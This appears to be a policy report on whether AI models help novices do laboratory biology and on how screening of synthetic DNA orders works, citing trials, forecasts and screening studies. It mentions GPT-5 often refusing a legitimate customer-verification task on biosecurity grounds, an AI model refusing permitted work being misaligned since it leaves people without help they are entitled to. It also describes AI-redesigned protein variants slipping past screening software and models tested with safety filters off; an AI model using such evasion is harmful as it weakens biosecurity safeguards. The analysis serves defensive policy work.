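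Anthropic argues that the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. It also plans to give verified researchers fuller access, which would answer much of the objection if the checks are quick and open to small laboratories. But a two-person company or a university in a poor country may find it harder to qualify than a large drug company would.

The dispute in open science is over data. Some researchers have proposed controls on the small share of viral data that could most help someone design a dangerous pathogen. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), they argue in their framework that "responsible governance and scientific progress are not contradictions". This argument is more convincing for narrow limits than for broad ones, since narrow limits would let researchers in other areas carry on as before.

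Focusing on AI-enabled weapons can also draw attention away from existing threats. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) write that imagined AI weapons dominate the headlines while Russia uses a chemical weapon in Ukraine and the United States closes offices that specialise in such threats. Arnold has worked on arms control for 15 years and Mauroni on chemical and biological defence for 40. They accept that the worries about AI "may be valid" but want a proper threat assessment before those worries displace existing dangers. Their argument applies most to defence budgets and expert staff, and less to rules for AI companies and DNA suppliers, which draw little on either.

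### Small risk or poor measurement

Ouagrham-Gormley is closest to the view that the risk is small. She opposes regulation as a first response and wants researchers to study what scientists can actually do with AI, though she doesn't call it harmless. Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University, writing after July 2025, called AI-assisted bioweapons a possibility that "remains distant". Olvera thinks AI has not yet changed an attacker's calculation much, but that automated laboratories could.

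Peppin, Reuel and colleagues think the risk is poorly measured. They wrote that dismissing it "would be irresponsible", and asked for studies of the whole chain and closer attention to models built for biology. In November 2026, two of them, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, joined Arvind Narayanan in calling society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Harvard's Belfer Center warns that heavy rules could slow medical progress and weak ones could permit a catastrophe. It suggests detecting outbreaks earlier, for example by monitoring wastewater, which would help whether or not AI played any part.

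Ouagrham-Gormley supports some controls. She wants the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, to include on-site inspections, because the mere prospect of a visit has led past programmes to halt work or destroy stocks. She also wants more countries to adopt export controls, which force secret programmes to make do with materials and equipment that may not work together. Similar reasoning supports mandatory screening of DNA orders. If the difficulty of getting materials and skills has protected the world better than secrecy about biology, there is a good case for keeping the materials hard to get.

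## Does AI help non-experts do laboratory biology?

Both sides agree that AI models can answer difficult biology questions, but they disagree about whether these models help someone with no training get further in a laboratory than the internet alone would. Until recently there was little evidence, because the few hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. Two larger studies published in February 2026 seem to conflict. Novices with AI did far better on computer-based tasks but no better at completing a sequence of laboratory work.

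### A written test that models pass

Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of troubleshooting questions behind the 1.5% forecast, in April 2025. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Someone tossing a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024.

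Under this strict marking, expert virologists averaged 22%. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them on questions within their own specialties. The ban on consulting colleagues favours the AI a little, since a virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask one for help, but it seems unlikely to explain a lead over nearly all of them.

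The test has become less useful for judging risk now that models score higher than experts. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that developers used to cite below-expert scores as evidence that a model was safe, but can no longer do so because models beat experts on most biology tests.

A high score also doesn't show that a novice could get equally good answers from the model. The question's writer had already noticed the problem, picked out the relevant details and described them in the right terms. A novice has to do all of this before the model can help, and then judge whether the answer makes sense.

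### Eight weeks at the bench

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. All participants first had four hours of training in how to use AI models.

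Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, had nobody to ask, and had to choose their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The AI group had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with their safety filters switched off, so blocked answers probably don't explain the outcome.

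The tasks used only harmless materials and represented the stages of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
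| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. On the main measure, four people succeeded with AI and five without it, which is too few successes for a firm conclusion. The interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

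The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. This analysis deserves less weight than the planned one because they turned to it only after so few people had finished. Still, the upper end of the interval suggests that in the summer of 2025, AI probably did not triple a novice's chance of completing this kind of task.

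There were other signs of a modest benefit. The AI group grew cells about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded in growing cells, against 63% of those without. That difference is statistically significant on its own, but the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so it is weaker evidence than it would be as the only test.

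More than half of the novices managed to grow cells with only the internet. Many people had expected this task to be hard without a teacher, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The result weakens the claim that such skills have to pass from one person to another. It also left AI less to add, since the internet was already enough for many people.

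### What held the novices back

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture. Heavier users were no more likely to succeed in growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them things that text did not. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped them.

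Assembling DNA was the only task in which the AI group did worse, and it accounts for that group's poor main result. The published rates imply that 14 people with AI and nine without it produced the harmless virus. But only four of the 14 had also assembled the DNA correctly, compared with five of the nine.

At first this looked like a lack of manual skill, because in the original analysis 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials for the DNA task and only 12 completed it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and others at SecureBio and RAND, gives a different explanation, based on a review of the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Many participants had requested several candidate materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people had a plan that could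 have worked.

Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count. Choosing the materials is done entirely on a computer, and the models often gave bad advice about it. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a sound plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 participants, roughly a third, would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been better at lab work. Even so, the reanalysis makes it hard to read the trial as proof that hands-on skill was the main barrier.

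In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, also of SecureBio, argue more broadly against relying on that barrier. They sort tacit knowledge by how long it takes to acquire. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and to run a whole procedure in weeks to months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

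The trial supports their view of manual technique, since 78% of the internet-only group learned to measure liquids accurately. It gives less support to their conclusion about misuse. About 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks in eight weeks, even though Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. Participants also never had to combine the tasks into one project. But they could not study between sessions, and a determined person could take much longer than eight weeks.

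### Much better answers on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested novices on eight sets of problems that they could solve without a laboratory. Forty-seven people with technical backgrounds worked on long coding and design problems, typically one each, with or without AI. Another ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also available in the laboratory trial.

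The study's best-known finding is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is a ratio of odds, where

odds of a correct answer = p ÷ (1 − p)

and p is the share of answers that are correct. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. That is still a large effect, much larger than anything the laboratory trial found.

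On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices, who had little or no biology training, scored 28% with AI and 5% without it. Virologists who had only the internet averaged 22%. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The exception was a molecular biology test, where the novices scored 25% and the experts 33%.

On one long virology problem, AI made no clear difference. Novices scored 53% with it and 58% without it. The researchers suspect this was because they gave both groups the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. If so, much of AI's advantage elsewhere may have come from finding the right information. However, the result is hard to interpret because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

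The study has other weaknesses. The scores on the written tests came from only ten people, and everyone knew whether they were using AI. Some participants already had experience in testing AI models, which might make them better than most beginners at getting useful answers. But the study may understate what the models could do, because models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. The researchers also found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards, but some could have met an obstacle without mentioning it.

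### Why both results can be true

Both studies used similar models, so the difference in results must come mostly from the tasks. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Part of the reason is that laboratory work takes manual skill, which is hard to convey in a text conversation. The reanalysis of the DNA task suggests that errors also matter far more in a laboratory than on a test.

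An accuracy of 17% is a big improvement on 5%, but it still means that about five answers in six are wrong. Mistakes matter more in a laboratory than on a test, because a wrong choice of materials can ruin everything that follows, and the novice may not find out for days. People using AI also could not reliably tell which answers to trust. In the computer-based study, the answers they reported being 100% confident in were right only about 45% of the time.

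A long procedure also hides partial help. Imagine a project with five stages, each of which a novice has a 50% chance of completing:

- Without help, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.
- If AI raises the chance at one stage to 90%, the total rises to about 6%.
- If AI raises all five stages to 90%, the total rises to 59%.

In a group of 77 people, help with one stage would raise the number of successes from about two to four, a difference too small for a trial of this size to detect. Active Site found that AI users got further but did not finish more often, which fits this pattern. The example also shows that if models improve until they help with every stage, the success rate could climb steeply after years of barely moving. That will not happen if some stages depend on skills that AI cannot teach.

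### What the forecasters expected

Most people who study this subject expected AI to help much more than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 77 forecasters to predict the trial's result before they saw it. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The actual figures were 6.6% with the internet alone and 5.2% with AI.

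The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% without AI and 40% with it. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%, and biosecurity experts fell in between. There were only 17 virologists, so the gap between the groups could partly be due to chance. But the gap fits Ouagrham-Gormley's observation that people who know the work can underestimate how hard it is for others. It also counts against the sceptical argument that people worry about AI and biology because they have never worked in a laboratory.

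Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the result, the median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The result surprised many people, but their forecasts changed little, perhaps because many forecasters expected models to improve before 2028 or had never thought that complete novices posed the main danger.

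FRI's 0.7% forecast assumed a 2026 repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The forecast was 0.3% if only 5% succeeded with AI. So a fivefold increase in the success rate with AI would slightly more than double the estimated risk.

That makes sense if novices account for only part of the risk. Suppose a share *s* of the risk comes from people who would become five times as likely to succeed, and the rest stays the same. The total risk would then be 1 + 4*s* times as large. An increase from 0.3% to 0.7% is a factor of about 2.3, so *s* would be about one-third. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but their answers are consistent with most of the risk coming from people who already have the skills, or from accidents, which FRI also counted.

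Few of the forecasters expected such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group in a 2026 repeat was 7%, barely above the 2025 figure. But models passed the virology test sooner than forecasters expected, so this forecast could be wrong too.

### Tests of newer models

The trial's results apply to the AI available in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, because the models and people's skill in using them were changing quickly. METR notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and that people can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

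Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions better. Both changes should especially help novices, who are less able to spot errors or phrase questions well. But better planning advice would not remove the difficulties that come later.

AI agents could also help by doing the computer work themselves. In a RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as agents. Many scored around 80% when asked which specialised biology software suited a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. The agents could also run two such programs, though most did so unreliably. Adding biological detail to the request did not consistently improve their work, so even an expert user might struggle to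 get dependable results. The study tested only the first steps of using the software and included no human novices.

Agents are also still poor at deciding what to do next in real research. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave them records from real laboratories up to a decision point and asked for the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge to choose correctly. An experienced scientist might supply that hint, but a beginner probably could not. The test had only 20 tasks, from drug discovery and genomics, and each agent tried each task once, so it is weak evidence of how agents would handle the simpler, well-documented procedures in the Active Site trial.

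Developers have also started testing AI on more ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI reasoned that earlier tests relied on tidy charts and images chosen for scientific papers, whereas real laboratories produce failed experiments and ambiguous images. These tasks are closer to the help a novice would need, but they still test the agent working alone.

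Only another trial in which people do laboratory work can show how much these improvements matter. In early November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described greater uplift as something future studies could find. METR wants a trial roughly every six months. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one widely used set of written biology questions. METR thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run such trials well. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year.

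### Results that would change minds

Evidence that AI greatly helps novices in the laboratory should persuade sceptics most. METR gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would clearly matter for policy. If about 5% of novices completed the core tasks without AI, this gain would mean that one in five did so with it. A trial as large as Active Site's would usually detect such a gain. Some sceptics would still object that participants were given their materials and did each task separately. A trial in which novices planned and completed a harmless project from start to finish would answer much of that objection and also test Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that fitting the steps together is a separate skill.

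People who think AI has opened a new risk area should become less worried if late-2026 models also fail to help novices. To be convincing, the trial would need more participants or easier tasks, so that its result didn't again depend on nine successes. Participants would also need more practice with AI, because otherwise proponents could attribute the result to inexperience. If well-trained users with the best agents still did no better than people with only the internet, it would be hard to argue that novices are a growing danger.

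Such a result would not settle whether people with some training gain the most from AI, as Moulange and Chan and colleagues think. Active Site found no sign that prior biology experience changed the benefit of AI, but it could check this only for growing cells, and its participants were all close to beginners. A trial with graduate students or small skilled teams would test the claim properly. METR expects such trials to be considerably harder, because skilled people are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define. It wants pilot studies to begin now.

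## How screening of synthetic DNA orders works

Many biosecurity experts rank screening DNA orders first among the policy options, because a digital design is harmless until it becomes a physical molecule, and most people who need DNA order it from a company. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening. Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a notice from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter.

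### Why many experts begin with DNA

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) makes the fullest case for focusing policy on synthetic DNA. Staff of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds work on DNA security, wrote it, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published it. They and their research partners compared more than 200 places where policy might intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic virus uses it, whereas controls on most other items would affect only a few kinds of threat. A supplier also learns more from a DNA order than from an order for pipettes, because it can see the requested sequence as well as who the customer is. And gene-length DNA is hard to make without specialised equipment, so few companies sell it. IFP counts about 200 worldwide, with 33% in China,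 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

Cost no longer offers much protection. In 2002, scientists spent $300,000 making the genome of a small virus from scratch, and IFP estimates that the materials would now cost less than $1,000.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thinks screening is necessary but worries that it leaves other routes open, since scientists have many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Sentinel Bio's staff partly agree with her and consider live pathogens a comparably important chokepoint, because anyone who has a live pathogen can modify it instead of building a genome. This limits what screening can do about people who already work with pathogens, but it matters less for people whom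 AI might newly enable, most of whom have no such access.

### From order to decision

Suppliers start by checking who the customer is. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares guidance from the American and British governments, the main industry group and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). All four call for an identity check on every customer and closer questioning of anyone who orders a sequence of concern. For the identity check, most customers give a name, an institution and contact details, which the supplier may compare with sanctions lists.

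Software then compares the ordered sequence with databases of known organisms and toxins. Under the traditional "best match" rule, it flags a stretch of DNA if the closest match belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin. It ignores a stretch that also occurs in an unregulated organism, because dangerous and harmless species share many genes.

Legitimate orders can be flagged, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests regularly need DNA from dangerous pathogens. Someone at the supplier therefore has to find out whether the customer has a good reason for the order. The reviewer may look at publications, grants and permits, or ask the customer's biosafety officer to confirm the project. Customers must also describe the intended use, though some write only "research purposes". EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), written after workshops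 with suppliers, software developers and officials, recommends that the supplier refuse the order if it still cannot establish that the customer is legitimate. The supplier should also report an illegitimate order to the authorities and keep a record, which could help investigators trace the DNA later.

These checks can be unfair to honest customers. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that an order from a private email account may well come from a genuine scientist, because staff at some established African universities commonly use such accounts. Some highly reputable laboratories also have no formal process for approving projects. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva nonprofit, therefore lets customers prove their legitimacy in several ways. This makes access fairer but leaves more to each reviewer's judgement.

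### The cost of checking people

Checking a DNA sequence costs a supplier far less than checking the customer who ordered it. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a flagged order costs about £0.53 in sequence checks and £73 in customer checks. Averaged over all gene-length orders, sequence checks cost £0.10 and customer checks cost £0.95.

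Much of the expense of screening customers comes from searching public records, which AI can do. Acelas and colleagues gave five language models 41 profiles of real researchers, each with an invented order for a sequence of concern. The best model judged 90.2% of the checks correctly, compared with 89.0% for two experts. The cost per customer, including the time a person took to make the final decision, fell from $14.04 to $1.18. Acelas and colleagues had to leave out several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, because they often refused the task on biosecurity grounds.

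The savings look real, but the accuracy result is less certain because the sample was small and the person who marked the answers could tell which came from AI. The profiles also belonged to real scientists, some at sanctioned institutions, so the experiment did not test whether AI can spot an impostor.

### How accurate the software is

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has built a test that suppliers and software developers can use to show they meet a basic standard. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 999 fragments of DNA, about half from regulated pathogens and half from harmless organisms. NIST removed the labels and put the fragments through six screening tools. Every tool caught at least 95% of the dangerous fragments and classified at least 97% of all fragments correctly. One or two tools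 missed each of 43 dangerous fragments, and all six caught the rest.

NIST deliberately chose clear cases, so this is a minimum standard and does not show how the tools cope with difficult orders. The trial also had far more dangerous sequences than a supplier would normally see, which makes false alarms look less important than they are. Across the six tools, harmless fragments set off a false alarm about 1% of the time. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders, of which 100 contain a sequence of concern:

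- A tool that catches 95% of them flags 95 orders correctly.
- With a 1% false alarm rate, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless orders.
- At £73 for each customer check, reviewing all 1,094 flagged orders costs about £80,000.

More than nine in ten flags would be false alarms, and most of the correct flags would probably be for orders from legitimate scientists. Laird and colleagues warn that too many false alarms can tire reviewers and cause them to miss a real threat. General-purpose software would make this worse. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a study in which an average of 34% of results from BLAST, the standard tool for comparing sequences, wrongly indicated a sequence of concern.

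Some errors arise because experts disagree about what is dangerous. Most genes in even a very dangerous bacterium contribute little to the harm it causes, and scientists do not understand many of them. In *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026) ran about 1.1 million sequences through four screening tools. The tools agreed on 80.5% and gave conflicting answers on 4.4%, and for the rest there was too little evidence to decide. For sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins, the tools agreed on only 52.8%. A consortium of suppliers, software developers and scientists then wrote common rules, which have so far resolved 44.3% of the disputes over regulated viruses but only 10.7% of disputes overall. Without a common definition, a regulator cannot fairly penalise a supplier for missing a dangerous sequence, though agreement between the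 tools does not prove that they are right.

Even good screening software does not help if a supplier does not run it or ignores its warnings. In a 2025 study, outsiders placed test orders with suppliers, and the results suggested that many had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Critics disputed the study's methods, but IFP says several unpublished studies support the general conclusion. Readers cannot examine those studies, because publishing them could reveal weaknesses. Even so, the weakest part of screening seems to be how suppliers apply it, since the software does well on clear cases.

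### Sequences that AI has redesigned

Most screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, so an AI model might defeat it by redesigning a dangerous protein to work the same way with a very different sequence. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues from other organisations tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). They worked with four DNA synthesis companies, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a page by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-author. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the team used AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and thousands of them got past the software.

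The team and the software's developers repaired the tools, which then flagged about 97% of the redesigned proteins. Testing the defences before an attacker did was a success, but the tools still missed about 3%, so sequence screening should not be the only safeguard.

The team had generated the variants on a computer and had not shown that any worked. In a later laboratory study, researchers redesigned harmless proteins and found that current AI tools may not be able to change a sequence enough to escape the repaired software while preserving what the protein does. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the repaired software could recognise redesigned proteins from short pieces of their DNA in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two of the four tools did this well without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. The researchers concluded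 that repaired tools are effective against widely used design models, but would fail if AI could make working proteins that barely resemble natural ones.

That conclusion dates from July 2026, and Sentinel Bio has since become less confident. In November, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents may have made many current screening procedures inadequate without further fixes. They still expect improved screening to work, but say they would give it lower priority if it became much less reliable.

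The long-term alternative is software that predicts what a sequence does, whatever it resembles. Such software could also reduce false alarms, since it would not have to flag a harmless gene just because the gene comes from a dangerous organism. Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond sequence similarity* that this task is easier than it sounds, because a supplier needs to know only whether it can confidently rule out certain kinds of harm, not everything a protein does. They would start with toxins, whose effects scientists understand fairly well, and leave more complicated functions until later.

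However, each new detector adds false alarms. If 100 independent detectors each wrongly flagged one harmless sequence in 1,000, together they would flag nearly 10% of harmless sequences (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Training the detectors also requires data on which changes leave a toxin working, and that information could help an attacker. Abel and colleagues propose keeping this data in secure institutions and giving suppliers only the finished detectors. As of July 2026, no software of this kind was ready for routine use, so for now function prediction can only supplement lists of known threats.

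### Short sequences and shared information

Screening rules also need a minimum sequence length. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the draft American guidance of 2009 covered double-stranded DNA of at least 200 bases, the chemical letters of the genetic code. It left out sellers of short single strands because assembling a dangerous pathogen from longer pieces was much easier. Better assembly methods have weakened that reasoning, and Monrad and colleagues now say that screening only gene-length DNA is not enough. The new American policy and the ISO standard both set the minimum at 50 bases, although *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the ISO standard leaves out RNA, which many viruses of concern use for their genomes.

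A lower minimum length extends screening to shorter orders but makes it harder. A short sequence from a dangerous organism is more likely to also occur in harmless ones, and it gives the software less sequence to compare. IFP estimates that up to five times as many companies make short pieces as make gene-length DNA, so a rule that covers short pieces must reach many more small firms. Some software can screen pieces shorter than 50 bases with few false alarms, which suggests that the number of firms may be a bigger obstacle than the technology.

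Short pieces also make it more important for suppliers to share information. If a customer splits an order among several suppliers, each may see only a harmless-looking part. A clearinghouse that compared orders across companies could detect the split order, and IFP says early efforts to build one have begun. But orders can reveal unpublished research and trade secrets, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, notes that many companies are reluctant to disclose order data.

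Screening a DNA order can put either the customer's privacy or the security of the screening database at risk. A supplier that runs the software on its own computers can keep orders private, but it needs its own copy of the database, which may contain sensitive information about threats. If a single organisation holds the database, it can protect it better, but every supplier has to send it queries, which could reveal what customers are ordering. Some cryptographic tools can ease this conflict by comparing scrambled versions of short sequences instead of readable ones.

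Sharing information could also save honest customers time. A scientist who orders from three companies now has to prove their legitimacy to each one. IFP proposes a credential that scientists would earn once and use with every DNA supplier, and with AI companies that offer verified researchers fuller access. The credential would also help reveal suspicious patterns, but a stolen or wrongly issued one would be accepted everywhere.

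### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

Supplier screening cannot cover DNA that a laboratory makes on its own benchtop synthesizer. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* (2025) says that newer machines can make pieces of up to 120 bases, compared with about 50 for older ones. Most genes are much longer, and IFP says that few of the machines are in use, but it expects them to become more capable and more common.

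A manufacturer can check who buys a DNA synthesis machine, but this does not control what the buyer makes with it or who else uses it. A stronger option is to have the machine request approval for every job. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the November 2026 policy requires new machines to refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Some laboratories keep their equipment offline to protect confidential work, but IFP says modern cryptography makes it possible to screen jobs on machines with no network connection.

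Machines already in laboratories are harder to deal with. Gronvall notes that the policy applies only to new machines and merely encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace older ones. Building in controls now is much easier than adding them to thousands of machines later, but as far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody works on the problem full-time.

### How many suppliers screen, and how many need to

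The newest estimate of voluntary screening comes from ChinaTalk, which wrote in 2026 that firms with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity already screen their orders, but the figure may date from 2017. According to the Arms Control Association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen, estimated that year that its members had the same percentage of gene synthesis capacity. No more recent measurement seems to support the figure.

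A share of capacity can also be misleading, because an attacker needs only one small supplier that does not screen. The consortium had 34 members in 2025. Even if all of them sold gene-length DNA, they would be only about 17% of the roughly 200 companies that do. Some companies outside the consortium also screen, so the share of companies that screen is probably higher, but it could still be well below 80%.

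Screening costs a supplier money but mostly benefits the public, so a company that skips the checks can charge less than its competitors. It also seldom faces consequences for the risk it creates, because no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to make a biological weapon, and without good records investigators would struggle to trace such a weapon to the company that supplied the DNA.

Sentinel Bio and IFP aim for more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% of suppliers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests by then. They also want DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy, and attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers screen.

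IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden device that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which cars did. But the comparison is weak on coverage, because a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually pick one with the device, whereas an attacker may need only one successful order. IFP's model suggests that raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, and that the benefits grow quickly only above 50% or 60%.

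A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose an attacker picks suppliers at random, a share *c* of suppliers screen, and those that do catch a dangerous order with probability *e*. Each attempt then succeeds with probability

s = 1 − c × e

After each refusal, the attacker stops with probability *r*, either because they give up or because the police catch them. Otherwise they try again. Their overall chance of getting the DNA is

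s ÷ [s + r × (1 − s)]

If suppliers that screen catch 90% of dangerous orders, the results are:

| Suppliers that screen | 10% stop after a refusal | 50% stop | 90% stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 95% | 92% |
| 50% | 92% | 71% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 44% | 30% |
| 100% | 53% | 18% | 11% |

At 80% coverage, an attacker who almost always tries again after a refusal still gets the DNA four times in five. If nine in ten attackers stop after being refused, fewer than one in three get it. Reporting suspicious orders is therefore as important as refusing them. The table leaves out people who never place an order because they fear getting caught, so it may understate the benefit.

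It also assumes that attackers cannot tell which suppliers screen, which is hard to reconcile with rules that tell scientists to buy only from approved suppliers. EBRC wants a public list so that laboratories know which suppliers they may use. IFP warns that such a list also helps attackers work out which companies to try. A national requirement for every supplier to screen would largely remove this conflict within that country, because buyers would not need a list and attackers would have to assume that any company might screen their order.

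## What the law should require of DNA suppliers and laboratories

No U.S. federal law requires all companies that sell DNA to screen their orders. Instead, the government has told the scientists it funds which suppliers they may buy from. Hardly anyone in the debate opposes screening, but people disagree about whether to require it only for federally funded purchases or for all sales, who should check that suppliers do it, and how much one country can achieve alone.

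### From advice to a condition of funding

After scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, private companies acted before the government did, and by the mid-2000s they had written screening software that suppliers could choose to use. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes what followed as a series of reactive steps.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published voluntary guidance in 2010, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*. It dealt mainly with select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates most tightly. HHS revised the guidance in 2023 to cover all synthetic nucleic acids. Its Federal Register notice (2023) explains that laboratories can now convert RNA to DNA and back, so both need equal care, and that benchtop synthesizers have become more common.

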